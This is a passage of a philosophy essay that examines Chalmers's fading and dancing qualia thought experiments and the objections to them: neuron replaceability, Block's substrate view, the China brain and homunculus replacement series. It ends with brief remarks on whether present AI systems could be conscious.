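How unlikely it is that Joe would misjudge his faded experience depends on how we generalize from ordinary people. Everyone we know to be a good judge of their experience has both the organization of a human brain and its neurons, so our observations fit the claim that organization is enough just as well as the claim that neurons are needed too. A defender of the fading qualia argument can point out that Joe's other abilities, such as remembering names, doing sums and recognizing faces, do not depend on his neurons, so we might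 expect him to keep his ability to judge his experience. A critic will reply that a sum has the same answer whatever Joe is made of, whereas the dispute is about whether his experience is the same.

If the evidence on this point is equal, the defender can appeal to simplicity. Schwitzgebel concedes that it is in some respects more elegant to treat Chalmers, Robot and everyone in between as conscious and right about their experience. He thinks this will not persuade the intended audience, who already suspect that nature may be inelegant here. He seems right about people with independent reasons for a biological theory. But for someone with no view either way, simplicity is still a modest reason to expect Joe to be right.

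Schwitzgebel himself accepts a conclusion like Chalmers's, but for a different reason. The universe probably contains many intelligent alien species with bodies very unlike ours, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were among the few made of the right material for consciousness. This argument does not rely on anyone's reports about their own experience. If it succeeds, a neutral person has some reason to believe Joe, but they also have a reason to believe Robot and do not need the fading argument.

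## The dancing qualia argument: switching between two circuits

Even if the fading qualia argument shows that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person must be conscious too, the isomorph might still see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers points out that gradual replacement does not rule out this kind of inversion. As chips replace the neurons of someone looking at a ripe tomato, their experience could shift from red through purple to blue. A person halfway along would see purple and call it "red", because that would be their word for the experience tomatoes give them. Unlike Joe, they would not be badly wrong about their experience. It would be as vivid as they claimed, and any two shades they said looked different would look different.

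To rule out this kind of inversion, Chalmers needs a case where one person has both kinds of experience and should be able to tell them apart.

### Finding the pair

Chalmers assumes that he sees red when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph sees blue. He then considers the series of systems between them at intervals of 10 percent. Ten unnoticeable steps can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least two neighbours must differ noticeably. Suppose, for illustration, that red and blue are 100 just-noticeable differences apart, where a just-noticeable difference is the smallest a person can detect. At least one of the ten steps must then cover ten or more of these differences, however the experience changes along the way and wherever the large step falls.

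Two systems in the series therefore differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Chalmers imagines that he is one of them and calls the other Bill. Bill has a silicon circuit in a small region where Chalmers has neurons. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that Bill sees blue, although a smaller difference would be enough.

If the large step falls between 50 and 60 percent replacement, the person in the experiment already has a half-silicon brain, and a doubter has little reason to trust their reports about their experience. But Chalmers remarks that colour experience may depend mostly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, replacing that area alone could change an experience of red into one of blue, and the experiment could begin with an ordinary human brain.

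### Flipping the switch

Surgeons now build a circuit like Bill's and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. It receives the same signals as the neurons it copies, so its state keeps up with theirs, but its output is disconnected at first. A switch controls which of the two circuits affects the rest of the brain. If inverted qualia are possible, the experiment has the following stages.

| Stage | Circuit in use | Colour experienced | What the person says and judges |
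|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | neurons | red | "The apple looks red" |
| Backup installed | neurons | red | the same |
| Switch flipped | silicon | blue | the same |
| Switch flipped back | neurons | red | the same |

Installing the backup changes nothing, because the circuit does not yet affect anything else. Chalmers writes that he "might as well have eaten it." Once someone flips the switch, Chalmers is the same as Bill except for an idle piece of neural tissue, which the surgeons could destroy. Since Bill sees blue, Chalmers now does too. If someone keeps flipping the switch, his experience alternates between red and blue.

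When the switch is flipped, the subject's functional organization develops exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He does not jump, lose his train of thought or remark that something odd is going on. If judgments are functional states, he makes no new judgment either. Someone who rejects this view would have to say that swapping one circuit for an equivalent one could create the thought "My qualia just flipped". Chalmers finds this as hard to believe as the new thoughts Searle attributes to his trapped patient.

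Chalmers could therefore stare at the apple with full attention while its apparent colour jumped between red and blue, and notice nothing. He accepts that this is barely conceivable, but thinks it far more plausible that rational people who are paying attention can notice large changes in their experience. He concludes that functional isomorphs do not differ in this way.

The same procedure works against absent qualia. If experience faded along the series, some pair of systems a tenth apart would differ noticeably in vividness, and switching between them would make experience alternate between vivid and tepid. Mogensen's indeterminacy reply avoids this version of the argument, because on his view no system in the series has a tepid experience.

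Chalmers thinks someone could in principle carry out the experiment on him, though he sees no point because he already knows he would report a constant red. He expects that the experiment would leave him even more convinced and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute. His expectation is too optimistic, for the same reason that a patient's report settles nothing in Schneider's chip test.

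### Whether our own qualia might be dancing

Chalmers adds that if dancing qualia were possible, they might be happening to us all the time. The molecules in a brain move and their atoms change while the neurons keep functioning in the same way. Natural selection favors stability in that functioning but not in every other physical detail. If experience depends on the details of how a brain carries out its functions, these changes could be altering our experience from moment to moment. We dismiss this idea because we assume we would notice, but anyone who accepts that qualia could dance unnoticed when the circuits are switched has given up that assumption.

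He also claims that if a change from neurons to silicon matters, there is no principled reason why a change within the neurons should not. This seems too strong. A biological theorist might hold that experience depends on a particular chemical reaction, which a healthy brain keeps the same even as individual molecules are replaced. The theorist could then believe that their experience is stable, but they would have to justify this with a theory about brain chemistry, not just by saying that they would have noticed any change.

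The philosopher Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, uses evolution to argue for a similar conclusion. Suppose one brain chemical produces the look of red and another the look of blue, and swapping them would not affect how anyone thinks or behaves. Natural selection acts only on how we respond to the world, so it could not have kept the right chemical in the right place throughout vision, memory and imagination. Our colour experience would then probably be disordered, and Zuboff thinks it plainly isn't.

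This argument has two weaknesses. First, a feature that natural selection does not act on can still be uniform as a by-product of one that it favours. Blood is red throughout the body because of the molecule that carries oxygen, so its consistent colour needs no separate explanation. Second, Zuboff's confidence that his experience is orderly comes from his own judgments, and on the view he is attacking, he would make the same judgments if his qualia were disordered.

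### The loopholes Chalmers allows

The switch argument cannot rule out every possible difference between isomorphs. Chalmers discusses several exceptions and thinks none of them gives his opponent an attractive position.

If an isomorph runs much faster or slower than a human brain, surgeons could not expect one of its circuits to work in a human head. They could instead use a version of the isomorph slowed down or sped up to match the brain. The argument would then show that the material makes no difference to qualia at a matching speed, and leave open only whether a change of speed could invert them. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could.

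The argument also cannot rule out that experience depends directly on a person's history, because flipping a switch changes their circuits but not their past. For example, a person born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physically identical twin born in the North sees red. Chalmers replies that a person's past surely affects their experience by shaping their brain, but that here it would have to affect experience without leaving any trace in the brain.

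The argument also doesn't rule out very mild inversions. There might be nine shades between a dark red and a slightly darker one, with no noticeable difference between any two neighbours. An isomorph's experience could then differ from the original's by that much, because each 10 percent replacement would make no noticeable difference. Replacing more of the brain at once would leave only smaller inversions possible. With a quarter replaced at a time, an inversion could span only about four unnoticeable steps.

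Personal identity limits how much of the brain the switch can control. If it controlled half, someone could reasonably say that flipping it created a new person, who could not be expected to notice a change from someone else's experience. Chalmers suggests that the share could perhaps go as high as 20 or 25 percent. If colour depends mostly on one small area, however, a single switch could cover it, and the argument would apply to even the mildest noticeable inversion. Chalmers adds that tiny inversions, if possible, would be too slight to matter much, and that a world that permitted only tiny ones would be odd.

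The remaining loophole concerns experience that a person is not attending to, since the colours at the edge of someone's visual field could perhaps change without their noticing. An opponent would then have to say that organization fixes the colours people attend to but not the others. If red at the edge had changed to green, it would presumably have to turn back to red whenever the person attended to it.

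### A change of experience and an experience of change

When Chalmers replies to the personal identity worry, he assumes that a small enough replacement leaves one person who sees first red and then blue. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) challenge that assumption in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They agree that it would be very implausible for one person's colours to dance unnoticed, but deny that the thought experiment leads to this result.

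In their version, a man called Bob has a switch between his natural visual cortex and a silicon copy. They call Bob's body and brain with the natural cortex CarboBob, and the same body and brain with the silicon cortex SiliBob. CarboBob sees a red apple, and SiliBob sees a blue one. When someone flips the switch, SiliBob takes over from CarboBob as the system that speaks through Bob's mouth, and the experience changes from red to blue. But neither system necessarily experiences a change. Similarly, if one person leaves a room and another comes in, the new occupant has a different experience from the previous one, but neither person has to notice any difference.

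Van Heuveln and colleagues say that Chalmers equivocates between a change of experience and an experience of change. They think his wording encourages the mistake, because he writes of colours changing before "my eyes" and, once, before the system's "inner eye". These phrases suggest that the rest of the brain watches images that the visual cortex supplies. But the rest of the brain cannot see anything without a visual cortex.

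They do not insist that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people. They think one could reasonably tie a person's identity to either physical makeup or organization, and that choosing one would beg the question. They ask instead whether the newly connected system experiences any change when someone flips the switch. They think Chalmers needs the answer to be yes, and they offer three arguments that it is no.

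One argument is that Bob can't experience a change of colour unless he remembers the earlier colour. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that people remember a visual experience by reactivating some of the mechanisms that produced it, including some in the visual cortex. If so, SiliBob remembers the apple using the silicon cortex, which produces blue. He sees a blue apple and remembers it as blue, so he experiences no change.

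In another argument, they imagine a switch that instantly destroys Bob's whole brain and creates a copy in the other material. The new silicon brain would have had the same experience even if no carbon brain had come before it, so its predecessor's red experience makes no difference to what it experiences. They think the original case is similar in every respect that matters, since whichever cortex is not in use has no effect on the system.

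Their last argument combines the other two. If SiliBob experienced a change, that experience would have to correspond to some physical state of his. But his physical state just after the flip is the same as if the silicon cortex had been in use all along, and then he would not experience a change. So he does not experience one after the flip either.

These arguments give good reason to think that nobody would experience a change, but Chalmers can agree, since he says that he would notice nothing. His objection is that one person's experience would change dramatically without that person being able to notice. This requires only that the same person first saw red and now sees blue. If so, the argument involves no equivocation, although it depends on a claim about personal identity.

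The claim is plausible for small replacements. People survive strokes that destroy part of the brain and change their abilities, whereas the switch leaves all of Bob's abilities, plans and habits of thought in place. Destroying and recreating the whole brain more plausibly produces a new person, so the variant resembles the original case less than van Heuveln and colleagues suggest.

Their point about memory is more damaging because it applies even if Bob is one person throughout. We trust people to notice large colour changes because their memory of the earlier colour ordinarily stays the same. If the switch changes both the colour and the memory at once, we should not expect Bob to notice. Unlike Joe, Bob would be right about the colour he sees now. He would be wrong about the colour he saw a second ago, and people are often wrong about the past. The strength of this reply depends on how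 people remember colours. Van Heuveln and colleagues say that psychological evidence supports their account, but do not discuss that evidence in detail.

### Zuboff's half-replaced visual cortex

The argument would not need memory if the two kinds of experience occurred at the same time, and Zuboff describes such a case. He starts with a gadget of wires and transistors that replaces a person's visual cortex and sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the cortex would have sent. The person will therefore speak and act as usual. Zuboff argues that their experience must also be the same, because if things looked different, the person might say so.

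To make the case more vivid, Zuboff imagines that a surgeon secretly replaces only the left half of a person's visual cortex with a gadget. That half processes the right side of the visual field, so when the person looks at a page, the left side looks normal. If the gadget changed their experience, the right side would look radically different, yet they would think, speak and behave as though both sides looked the same. He finds this absurd.

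In Zuboff's case, the person can compare the two sides without a switch and without relying on memory. It is also harder to claim that there are two subjects, since one person sees the whole page. Zuboff's case is therefore a better answer to van Heuveln and colleagues than Chalmers's own. Zuboff adds that the right side would clash with the person's visual memories, which he takes to be unchanged. Van Heuveln and colleagues would dispute that, but his argument doesn't need it.

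The half-replacement also shows that an inversion could go unnoticed for understandable reasons only if it were total, so that everything the person saw, remembered and imagined changed together. Philosophers usually describe someone whose colours have been swapped since birth this way. But if qualia depended on chemicals that could trade places without affecting how the brain works, the chemicals could trade places in just one half of the visual cortex. The person would then see one side of the world in swapped colours without knowing it. Someone who finds total inversion easy to imagine would also have to accept that this partial inversion is possible.

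Zuboff considers a real condition that looks like a counterexample. A lesion between the visual cortex and the speech centre can leave someone able to move around and handle things by sight while honestly saying that they see nothing. He thinks such a person has two visual states, each of which seems from within to be the only one. But the lesion changes how the brain works, so what the person says doesn't match what they do, whereas in the gadget case the two always match.

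Zuboff draws a stronger conclusion than Chalmers, who says only that unnoticed differences are very unlikely in our world. Zuboff thinks it would be a contradiction for someone to report honestly, on the basis of their experience, that both sides looked the same when they looked radically different. He concludes that function logically determines experience. However, the critic can deny that the report would be based on the experience in the relevant way. Schwitzgebel's introspection module raises the same problem for both arguments, since whatever part of the brain compares the two sides, or the two moments, would get its usual signals from each.

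Zuboff's gadget also needs less in common with the brain than Chalmers's chips do, because it only has to send the right signals, whatever goes on inside it. He claims that a shell firing at random would preserve a person's visual experience if by luck it sent the right impulses, although a lucky shell in place of the whole brain would have no mind. Chalmers's principle does not cover the lucky shell, because the shell's output does not depend on its input. But his switch argument also seems to extend beyond the principle. If surgeons used a backup circuit that looked up its responses in an enormous stored table, the person would still notice nothing. Anyone persuaded by the switch argument should probably accept that the table would preserve experience, even though it lacks the organization of the neurons it replaced.

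### Noisy circuits and missed changes

A different kind of objection is that the person might notice the switching after all. In the draft paper *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides supposes that the brain is partly random. Two circuits with the same organization could then drift into different states and produce slightly different outputs, even if they started out alike. Alternating between them might produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. Aides compares this to running a partly random program twice to make two abstract videos. Each video looks fine, but a third that alternates between their frames might look obviously wrong.

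Aides concedes that people might not register such a pattern as wrong, since the visual noise behind closed eyelids and the ringing of tinnitus seem rather like it. A more serious difficulty is that two circuits made of neurons would drift apart in the same way, so switching between them could produce the same disturbance with no change of material. A person who noticed something would be noticing the mismatch between the signals, and this would not be evidence about whether silicon changes colours. Surgeons could also remove the mismatch at the moment of each flip by bringing the backup into the same state as the neurons just beforehand.

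People sometimes fail to notice surprisingly large changes, a failure psychologists call change blindness. For example, some people do not notice when a stranger they are talking to is replaced by a different one while something briefly blocks their view. If people can miss this, perhaps it is less absurd that they could miss a change from red to blue.

Chalmers can reply that his principle covers only changes to which people are paying attention. This may not exclude the conversation case, since people usually attend to whoever is talking to them, though perhaps not to the features that change. It is also debatable whether they experienced those features in the first place. The clearer difference is that people can overcome change blindness once someone tells them what to look for. In the dancing case, no warning or effort would help, since the person's judgments would be the same however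 carefully they looked. Change blindness therefore gives us some reason to doubt that people notice every large change, but it is not an example of a change that a person attends to and cannot notice.

### Why the ranking changed

Chalmers originally thought dancing qualia made a stronger case than fading qualia, even against absent qualia. He expected some opponents to accept that qualia could fade, but wrote that dancing qualia were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept" because the change is so sudden and striking. Mogensen reports that Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010, when he published *The Character of Consciousness*, and now considers fading the stronger argument. Mogensen does not give Chalmers's reason.

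The objections above give good reasons for the new ranking. Joe is wrong about his current experience, so his mistake does not depend on memory or on whether he is still the same person. The person with the switch is wrong only about how their current experience compares with an earlier one. Zuboff's half-replacement avoids this weakness, but it still assumes that people would notice the difference, an assumption that critics of the fading argument already reject.

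The fading argument does not apply to inverted qualia, so if the switch argument is weaker, the case that a silicon isomorph would have the same experiences as the original person is weaker too. Someone could reasonably be fairly confident that the isomorph feels something when it looks at a tomato, but much less confident that it sees red.

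## Whether neurons could be replaced without changing function

Both replacement arguments need a chip that affects the rest of the brain exactly as a neuron does. The critics so far have granted Chalmers that such a chip is possible. Others doubt that anything except a neuron could do everything a neuron does. If they are right, the laws of nature rule out Joe and the person with the switch, so it matters much less how odd such people would be.

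### What a neuron does besides firing

In the simplest picture, a neuron adds up the signals it receives and either fires or stays silent. When it fires, an electrical pulse runs along its axon, the fibre that carries its output, and makes the far end release chemicals onto other neurons. In this picture, a chip that fired at the right moments and released the right chemicals could replace the neuron.

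The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the work neurons do tightly limits which materials could do it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, sets out many of her examples. The lengths of a neuron's fibres affect when its signals arrive, and small timing differences can have large effects. Its membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which let charged particles in and out and respond differently to different chemicals. Cao adds that some branches of a neuron produce local pulses that release chemicals nearby but rarely affect the cell body, so it isn't obvious that the whole neuron is the right unit to replace.

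Nitric oxide is especially hard to copy. Most chemical messengers act on receptors at the surface of a cell, but nitric oxide spreads freely, passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside. The neuroscientist Anil Seth says in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places.

The chips would also have to copy what cells other than neurons do. Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including the startle response. In Chalmers's thought experiment, the surgeons replace such cells too.

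A neuron also has to keep itself alive, and this work is hard to separate from its signalling. Adenosine, for instance, is part of the molecule that carries energy in cells, and it also acts as a signal in the brain. Cao notes that neurons have receptors for a similar molecule, guanosine, whose effects only partly overlap with those of adenosine. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, which found that some of a neuron's pulses protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip would not need this protection, but it would still have to produce those pulses because other neurons respond to them.

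Neurons also change their own state as they work, and Cao counts these changes as part of a neuron's output because they affect how it will respond later. The neurons that the surgeons leave in place might change too. Neurons grown in a dish develop unusual receptors because they get different growth factors, the chemicals that guide a cell's development. To prevent similar changes, the chips would have to supply the surviving neurons with whatever growth factors the missing cells had provided.

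An engineer might solve any one of these problems, but the critics argue that a replacement would have to solve all of them at once, at the speed of a living brain and in about the same space. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing. She thinks these demands could add up until the laws of nature made some simulations impossible in the time and space available. *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* (2022) makes a related argument from the unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information.

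Evolution helps explain why the brain's functions are so entangled. New functions evolve on top of old parts, so a feature that began as an accident can end up supporting many others. Cao calls this "generative entrenchment", a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An engineer designing a brain from scratch could keep the power supply separate from the signals, but natural selection did not require that separation.

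### Godfrey-Smith's reply to the replacement cases

Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), uses these facts to argue against the replacement cases. The chemical processes that keep a cell alive take place in water, at a scale of millionths of a millimetre. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with much more force than the cell's working parts can exert. A cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Living systems also keep changing as a result of their own activity, whereas engineers design computers so that running them changes them as little as possible.

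Godfrey-Smith infers that a silicon controller and a living brain could produce similar but never identical behaviour. Their responses might differ in timing, or in how much they varied from one occasion to the next. As chips replaced a person's neurons, the person's internal workings would change more and more, and their behaviour would have to change too. Flipping the switch in the dancing qualia case would suddenly change thought and behaviour at some level of detail. He concludes that nothing compels us to believe that the altered person has the kind of experience humans have.

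He thinks silicon would function differently from neurons, not that it could do everything neurons do and still feel nothing. He describes his view as a kind of functionalism on which the fine-grained functions of living cells matter more than philosophers usually suppose. He and Chalmers could therefore agree that a true functional duplicate of a person would have that person's experiences, but they disagree about whether a system without a metabolism could be such a duplicate.

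However, a small difference in behaviour doesn't make Joe much less puzzling. Suppose he answers questions a twentieth of a second later than Chalmers would and hesitates in slightly different places. He is no longer an exact isomorph, but he still stares at a red shirt, reasons well and calls it vivid. If he sees pale pink, his mistake is as large as before. A critic can avoid this result only if the replacement disturbs Joe's judgments about his experience, perhaps making him complain of dull colours or become confused. Crude chips might well do this, but the facts about nitric oxide and adenosine don't show that good ones would.

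Godfrey-Smith can answer that the many internal differences are what matter, and that the differences in behaviour are only a consequence of them. Chalmers trusts Joe's judgment because Joe has the same cognitive organization as he does. The more Joe's brain differs internally, the less reason Chalmers has to trust that judgment, even if Joe sounds the same. The fading argument can therefore still work with inexact chips, but it becomes weaker as the chips become less exact.

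### Chalmers's conditional reply

Chalmers anticipated the objection that no chip could do even one neuron's job, perhaps because no computation could reproduce what neurons do. He saw little evidence for this, but replied that it would not affect his principle, which covers only functional isomorphs. If no silicon system can be a functional isomorph, none can be a counterexample. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance, which does not say whether different materials can have the same organization.

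She uses the brain's colour to show how the two claims fit together. The brain is greyish pink, and its colour plays no part in how it works. Yet probably no green combination of materials could do everything a brain does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate of the brain, but it doesn't follow that thinking depends on being pink. Similarly, silicon might be unable to support a mind because it cannot do what neurons do, and not because neurons contain a special ingredient of experience.

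This reply protects the principle of organizational invariance but may leave it with very little to apply to. If only living cells can do what brain cells do, there could be no duplicates of people made from silicon, water pipes or a population. Mogensen points out, citing *The Conscious Mind*, that the principle is consistent with every naturally possible conscious system being composed of neurons, glia and the like. It would still imply, for example, that your experience stays the same when new atoms replace old ones in your brain, as long as the cells keep working the same way.

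Chalmers also considers the objection that replacement might be technically impossible, for example because there is no room for the chips. He replies that it is unclear why this would matter to the principle, since gradual replacement must be possible between at least some systems. Chips that don't fit into a human skull might fit into the head of a larger creature with a similar brain. He thinks it would be arbitrary if organization fixed experience in those systems but not in others.

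This is a good answer to an objection about space, but not to the claim that neurons do things no other material can do. Seth argues in a footnote that it is hard to learn much about our world by "just imagining" a situation that we have good reason to think its laws rule out. This criticism is serious because Chalmers's conclusion is about what our laws permit. Still, impossible cases can sometimes teach us about the actual world. Physicists reason about frictionless surfaces, for example, because real surfaces behave more like them as they get smoother. Neuron replacement would be a useful idealization of this kind if people with replacement chips came closer to normal functioning as the chips improved.

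Nobody knows whether neurons could be replaced without changing function. As evidence that a prosthetic neuron is possible in principle, Chalmers mentions artificial limbs and the prospect of artificial eyes, but none of these copies the chemistry inside a cell. The critics' evidence shows that neurons are very complicated, which makes an exact copy unlikely but leaves open how close an imperfect copy could come. Seth says that such arguments do not disprove that silicon could support consciousness, and only challenge the assumption that it must be able to.

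### How fine the match has to be

Whether a chip succeeds in copying a neuron depends on how finely we describe the neuron. Suppose, as a simplified example, that when neuron X fires, neuron Y fires two milliseconds later and neuron Z stays silent. X also releases a little nitric oxide, which spreads into Z and raises the level of a messenger molecule there. Engineers then build a system of three chips that copies the firing but leaves out the nitric oxide.

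| System | Y, after X fires | Z, after X fires | Messenger molecule in Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | fires | stays silent | rises |
| Chips | fires | stays silent | no counterpart |

The two systems have the same organization if we describe only which components fire and when, but not if we also describe the chemicals inside each cell, because the state of Z depends on X in the neurons but not in the chips.

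Chalmers requires a description detailed enough to determine what the whole system would do. If the messenger molecule makes Z easier to trigger an hour later, and Z's firing then affects what the person says, a description that omits the molecule is too coarse by his standard. But engineers could reproduce the effect without any gas by running a wire from chip X to chip Z that makes Z easier to trigger. If the molecule instead breaks down within a second and never affects anything else, his standard allows us to ignore it.

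The chemistry of neurons counts against silicon only if it affects what a person would do and no other material could have the same effects. Critics who want a finer match have to explain why chemistry that makes no difference to thought or behaviour should make a difference to experience. Chalmers's arguments are meant to make it hard to believe that such chemistry affects experience.

A very fine grain also makes the principle less useful. Cao acknowledges that it pushes functionalism towards biological chauvinism, the view that only creatures with our kind of biology have minds like ours. If the grain is fine enough, no two people have the same organization. The principle would then give us no reason to think that anyone else feels pain, although we are all confident that other people do.

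We may need different grains for different questions. Godfrey-Smith notes that experience has coarse and fine features, such as being in pain and being in a particular kind of pain. Cao summarizes a similar point that William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made in 1999. When we say that humans and octopuses are both in pain, we describe their mental states coarsely, and if we describe their brains just as coarsely, the brains have about as much in common as the pains do. A system might therefore need only a fairly coarse match to feel some pain, but a very fine match to feel exactly the same pain. If so, small differences between chips and neurons might change Joe's experience a little without removing it. This is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's conclusion, which is only that we have no reason to expect the usual kind of AI system to have experience relevantly similar to ours.

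### Block on what lies below computation

Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) defends the possibility that the material itself matters. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the article, he distinguishes the brain's computational processes from the subcomputational mechanisms that carry them out. In the change detector described earlier, turning on when A and B differ is a computational role, and the relay's magnet and the flag-bearer's arm are subcomputational mechanisms that fill it. Block suggests that consciousness might require particular biological mechanisms as well as the right computations.

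He recognizes that someone could describe the mechanism itself as a computation that smaller parts carry out. He replies that if we keep moving to smaller parts, we eventually reach something that isn't a computation, unless physical reality ultimately consists of information.

One mechanism he considers is the chemical part of the brain's electrochemical signalling, which lets one neuron inhibit another, making it less likely to fire. But he admits that some purely electrical connections also inhibit, so if chemistry matters to consciousness, it can't be only because the brain needs inhibition.

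*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, a post by Schwitzgebel, describes the view that a computer broadly equivalent to a frog in behaviour and function might still not be conscious, because silicon, unlike carbon, might be the wrong material. This is a stronger claim than that silicon could not do the same work, and the replacement arguments apply fully to it. On this view, if Joe's chips could fill every role that his neurons filled, his experience could fade while his judgments stayed the same. Block can accept this, since he already rejects Chalmers's premise about introspection.

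He could also avoid the problem by adopting Cao's view that only neural material could fill those roles. But then he and Chalmers would agree about every creature that could actually exist. They would disagree only about why brains are conscious, and no case could test that disagreement, because no system could have the right organization without the right material.

### The same standard applied to the China brain

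If copying a neuron's firing isn't enough, most versions of the China brain also fail to copy a brain. In Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's version, each citizen does the job of one neuron, and phone calls replace the neurons' pulses. Nothing in the phone network corresponds to nitric oxide spreading through tissue, to the blood supply or to changes in a cell's chemistry. By the standard that rules out silicon chips as replacements for neurons, this population is not a functional isomorph of a brain. Organizational invariance therefore doesn't imply that it feels anything, and the intuition that it feels nothing isn't evidence against the principle.

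Cao says the same about two other standard examples, Block's look-up-table machine (known as Blockhead) and Aunt Hilary, an ant colony that Douglas Hofstadter imagined as having a mind of its own. She thinks philosophers are wrong to describe these systems as having the right organization, because the laws of nature would not allow them to have it.

A commenter on an online post of Mogensen's paper adds that neurons respond to local signals without waiting for central instructions, whereas something central usually coordinates the steps of a computer program. This makes the commenter less sure that we should attribute consciousness to the China brain and digital minds, though they don't consider the point decisive. The objection applies better to Block's original version, in which satellites show everyone the current state, than to a version in which people simply answer their phones.

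We could add more people to copy the missing chemistry. But if each ion channel needed its own person, and each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had only ten thousand channels, the channels alone would take 860 trillion people. Few people who judged that the China brain feels nothing were imagining such a crowd.

It would therefore be inconsistent to dismiss the case of Joe because no chip could do a neuron's work and then treat a billion people with telephones as a real copy of a brain's organization. There is no inconsistency if the target is functionalism as an identity claim, because Block's crowd then need not be possible under our laws of nature.

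### Present AI systems

Organizational invariance doesn't imply that present AI systems such as language models are conscious, or that they aren't, because they are not functional isomorphs of brains. They don't reproduce a brain's neurons or even its pattern of firing.

Schwitzgebel thinks the neural replacement argument fails, partly because precisely copying a neuron would probably require another biological neuron. He adds that even if functionalism is true, it may be that no AI system we could build in the foreseeable future would have the right organization. Scientists develop theories of consciousness from evidence about humans and other animals, and he considers it a huge leap to apply them to AI systems, which have such different structures.

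He does not conclude that machines cannot be conscious. Some biological theorists hold that consciousness requires a system to maintain itself as living things do, but he replies that a robot could look for its own energy, find its own faults and build replacement parts. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, similarly argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, suggests that an artificial candidate for consciousness would need different hardware from today's computers. Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody knows whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and that we will build thousands or millions of disputed cases before anyone finds out.

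## From neurons to people: applying the replacement series to the China brain

The replacement series can end with people instead of chips. If surgeons replace the neurons one by one with people who do the same jobs, a conscious brain gradually turns into something very similar to the China brain. Anyone who thinks that the brain feels pain and the crowd does not must say where in the series the pain stops. The objections about nitric oxide and metabolism apply to people at least as much as to chips, so the series requires that each person can copy everything a neuron does that affects how the rest of the brain behaves.

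### Cuda's operations on Fred

Cuda described a series of this kind ten years before Chalmers's paper. He imagines many homunculi who know neurophysiology well, each carrying a tiny device that can read and change the state of a neuron. A man called Fred agrees to a series of operations. In the first, surgeons remove one neuron, A. A homunculus can do A's work by using its device to read the neurons that used to send signals to A, working out whether A would have fired, and setting the neurons that A used to affect.

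Each later operation replaces another neuron with a homunculus. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their homunculi have to signal to each other directly, as Chalmers's chips do. In the end Fred's head contains only homunculi signalling to one another, and he still talks and acts like Fred.

Cuda aims the argument only at physicalists who reject functionalism because it attributes consciousness to the wrong things, such as a brain simulator made of water pipes. He counts Searle among them. A dualist could say that Fred's soul departed at some point during the operations, and no fact about his neurons would contradict this. A physicalist holds that Fred's experience depends on the physical state of his head, and so has to find a physical change that ends it. The physicalist also cannot say that Fred's feelings faded while he went on describing them, if Cuda is right that nobody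 could be so badly wrong about their own experience.

### From billions of people to one

Chalmers extends his series in the same way. Surgeons replace his neurons one by one with tiny homunculi, and the resulting network is essentially Block's population controlling a robot. If tiny people are a problem, the homunculi can be normal-sized and stay outside the skull, connected to the body by radio. The middle of the series again contains someone like Joe, with about 43 billion neurons and 43 billion homunculi, who calls the red shirt vivid while seeing pale pink.

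The series can also go further, because the homunculi can double up. One of them takes over a colleague's job, keeping a written record of the state of each component, and this continues until a single homunculus does all the work. The three flag-bearers who detect changes in a distant light show how this is possible. If B goes home, A can do B's job as well by writing down B's state. If C leaves too, one person with a pencil does all three jobs. At each bell, that person looks at the light and writes a new line of marks, working from the line above. Here is the record after the light comes on:

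| Bell | Light | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the first | just on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| third | on | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C's column contains the same brief signal that the flags gave, but only if the operator keeps the earlier marks while working out the new ones. If they kept a single line and replaced each mark in turn, B would copy the new A instead of the old one. A and B would then always match when the operator worked out C, and C's column would never show a change in the light. The marks realize the organization only if each depends on the earlier marks as the rules require.

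For a brain, the operator would need about 86 billion marks on each line. If we started with one person per neuron, we would have to halve the crowd about 37 times to leave one person in charge of everything. Block's billion citizens would come partway through this series.

Chalmers notes that the last case is something like Searle's Chinese room. He accepts that, if the brain's causal organization survives, even if only among marks on paper, the same arguments suggest that the system has experiences. He does not expect the homunculus to have them, because it is only "a sort of causal facilitator," so his claim is consistent with Searle's point that the man in the room understands no Chinese. The original Chinese room is not in the series, though, because the man there might be following any rules that produce sensible replies, whereas Chalmers's operator copies one particular brain, neuron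 by neuron. Searle's version with water pipes laid out like neurons is much closer to Chalmers's case.

Many people will think a stack of paper is even less likely than a crowd to have a headache. Someone with that intuition needs to stop the series somewhere, and the obvious places to stop are where a crowd differs from a brain.

### Size, distance and speed

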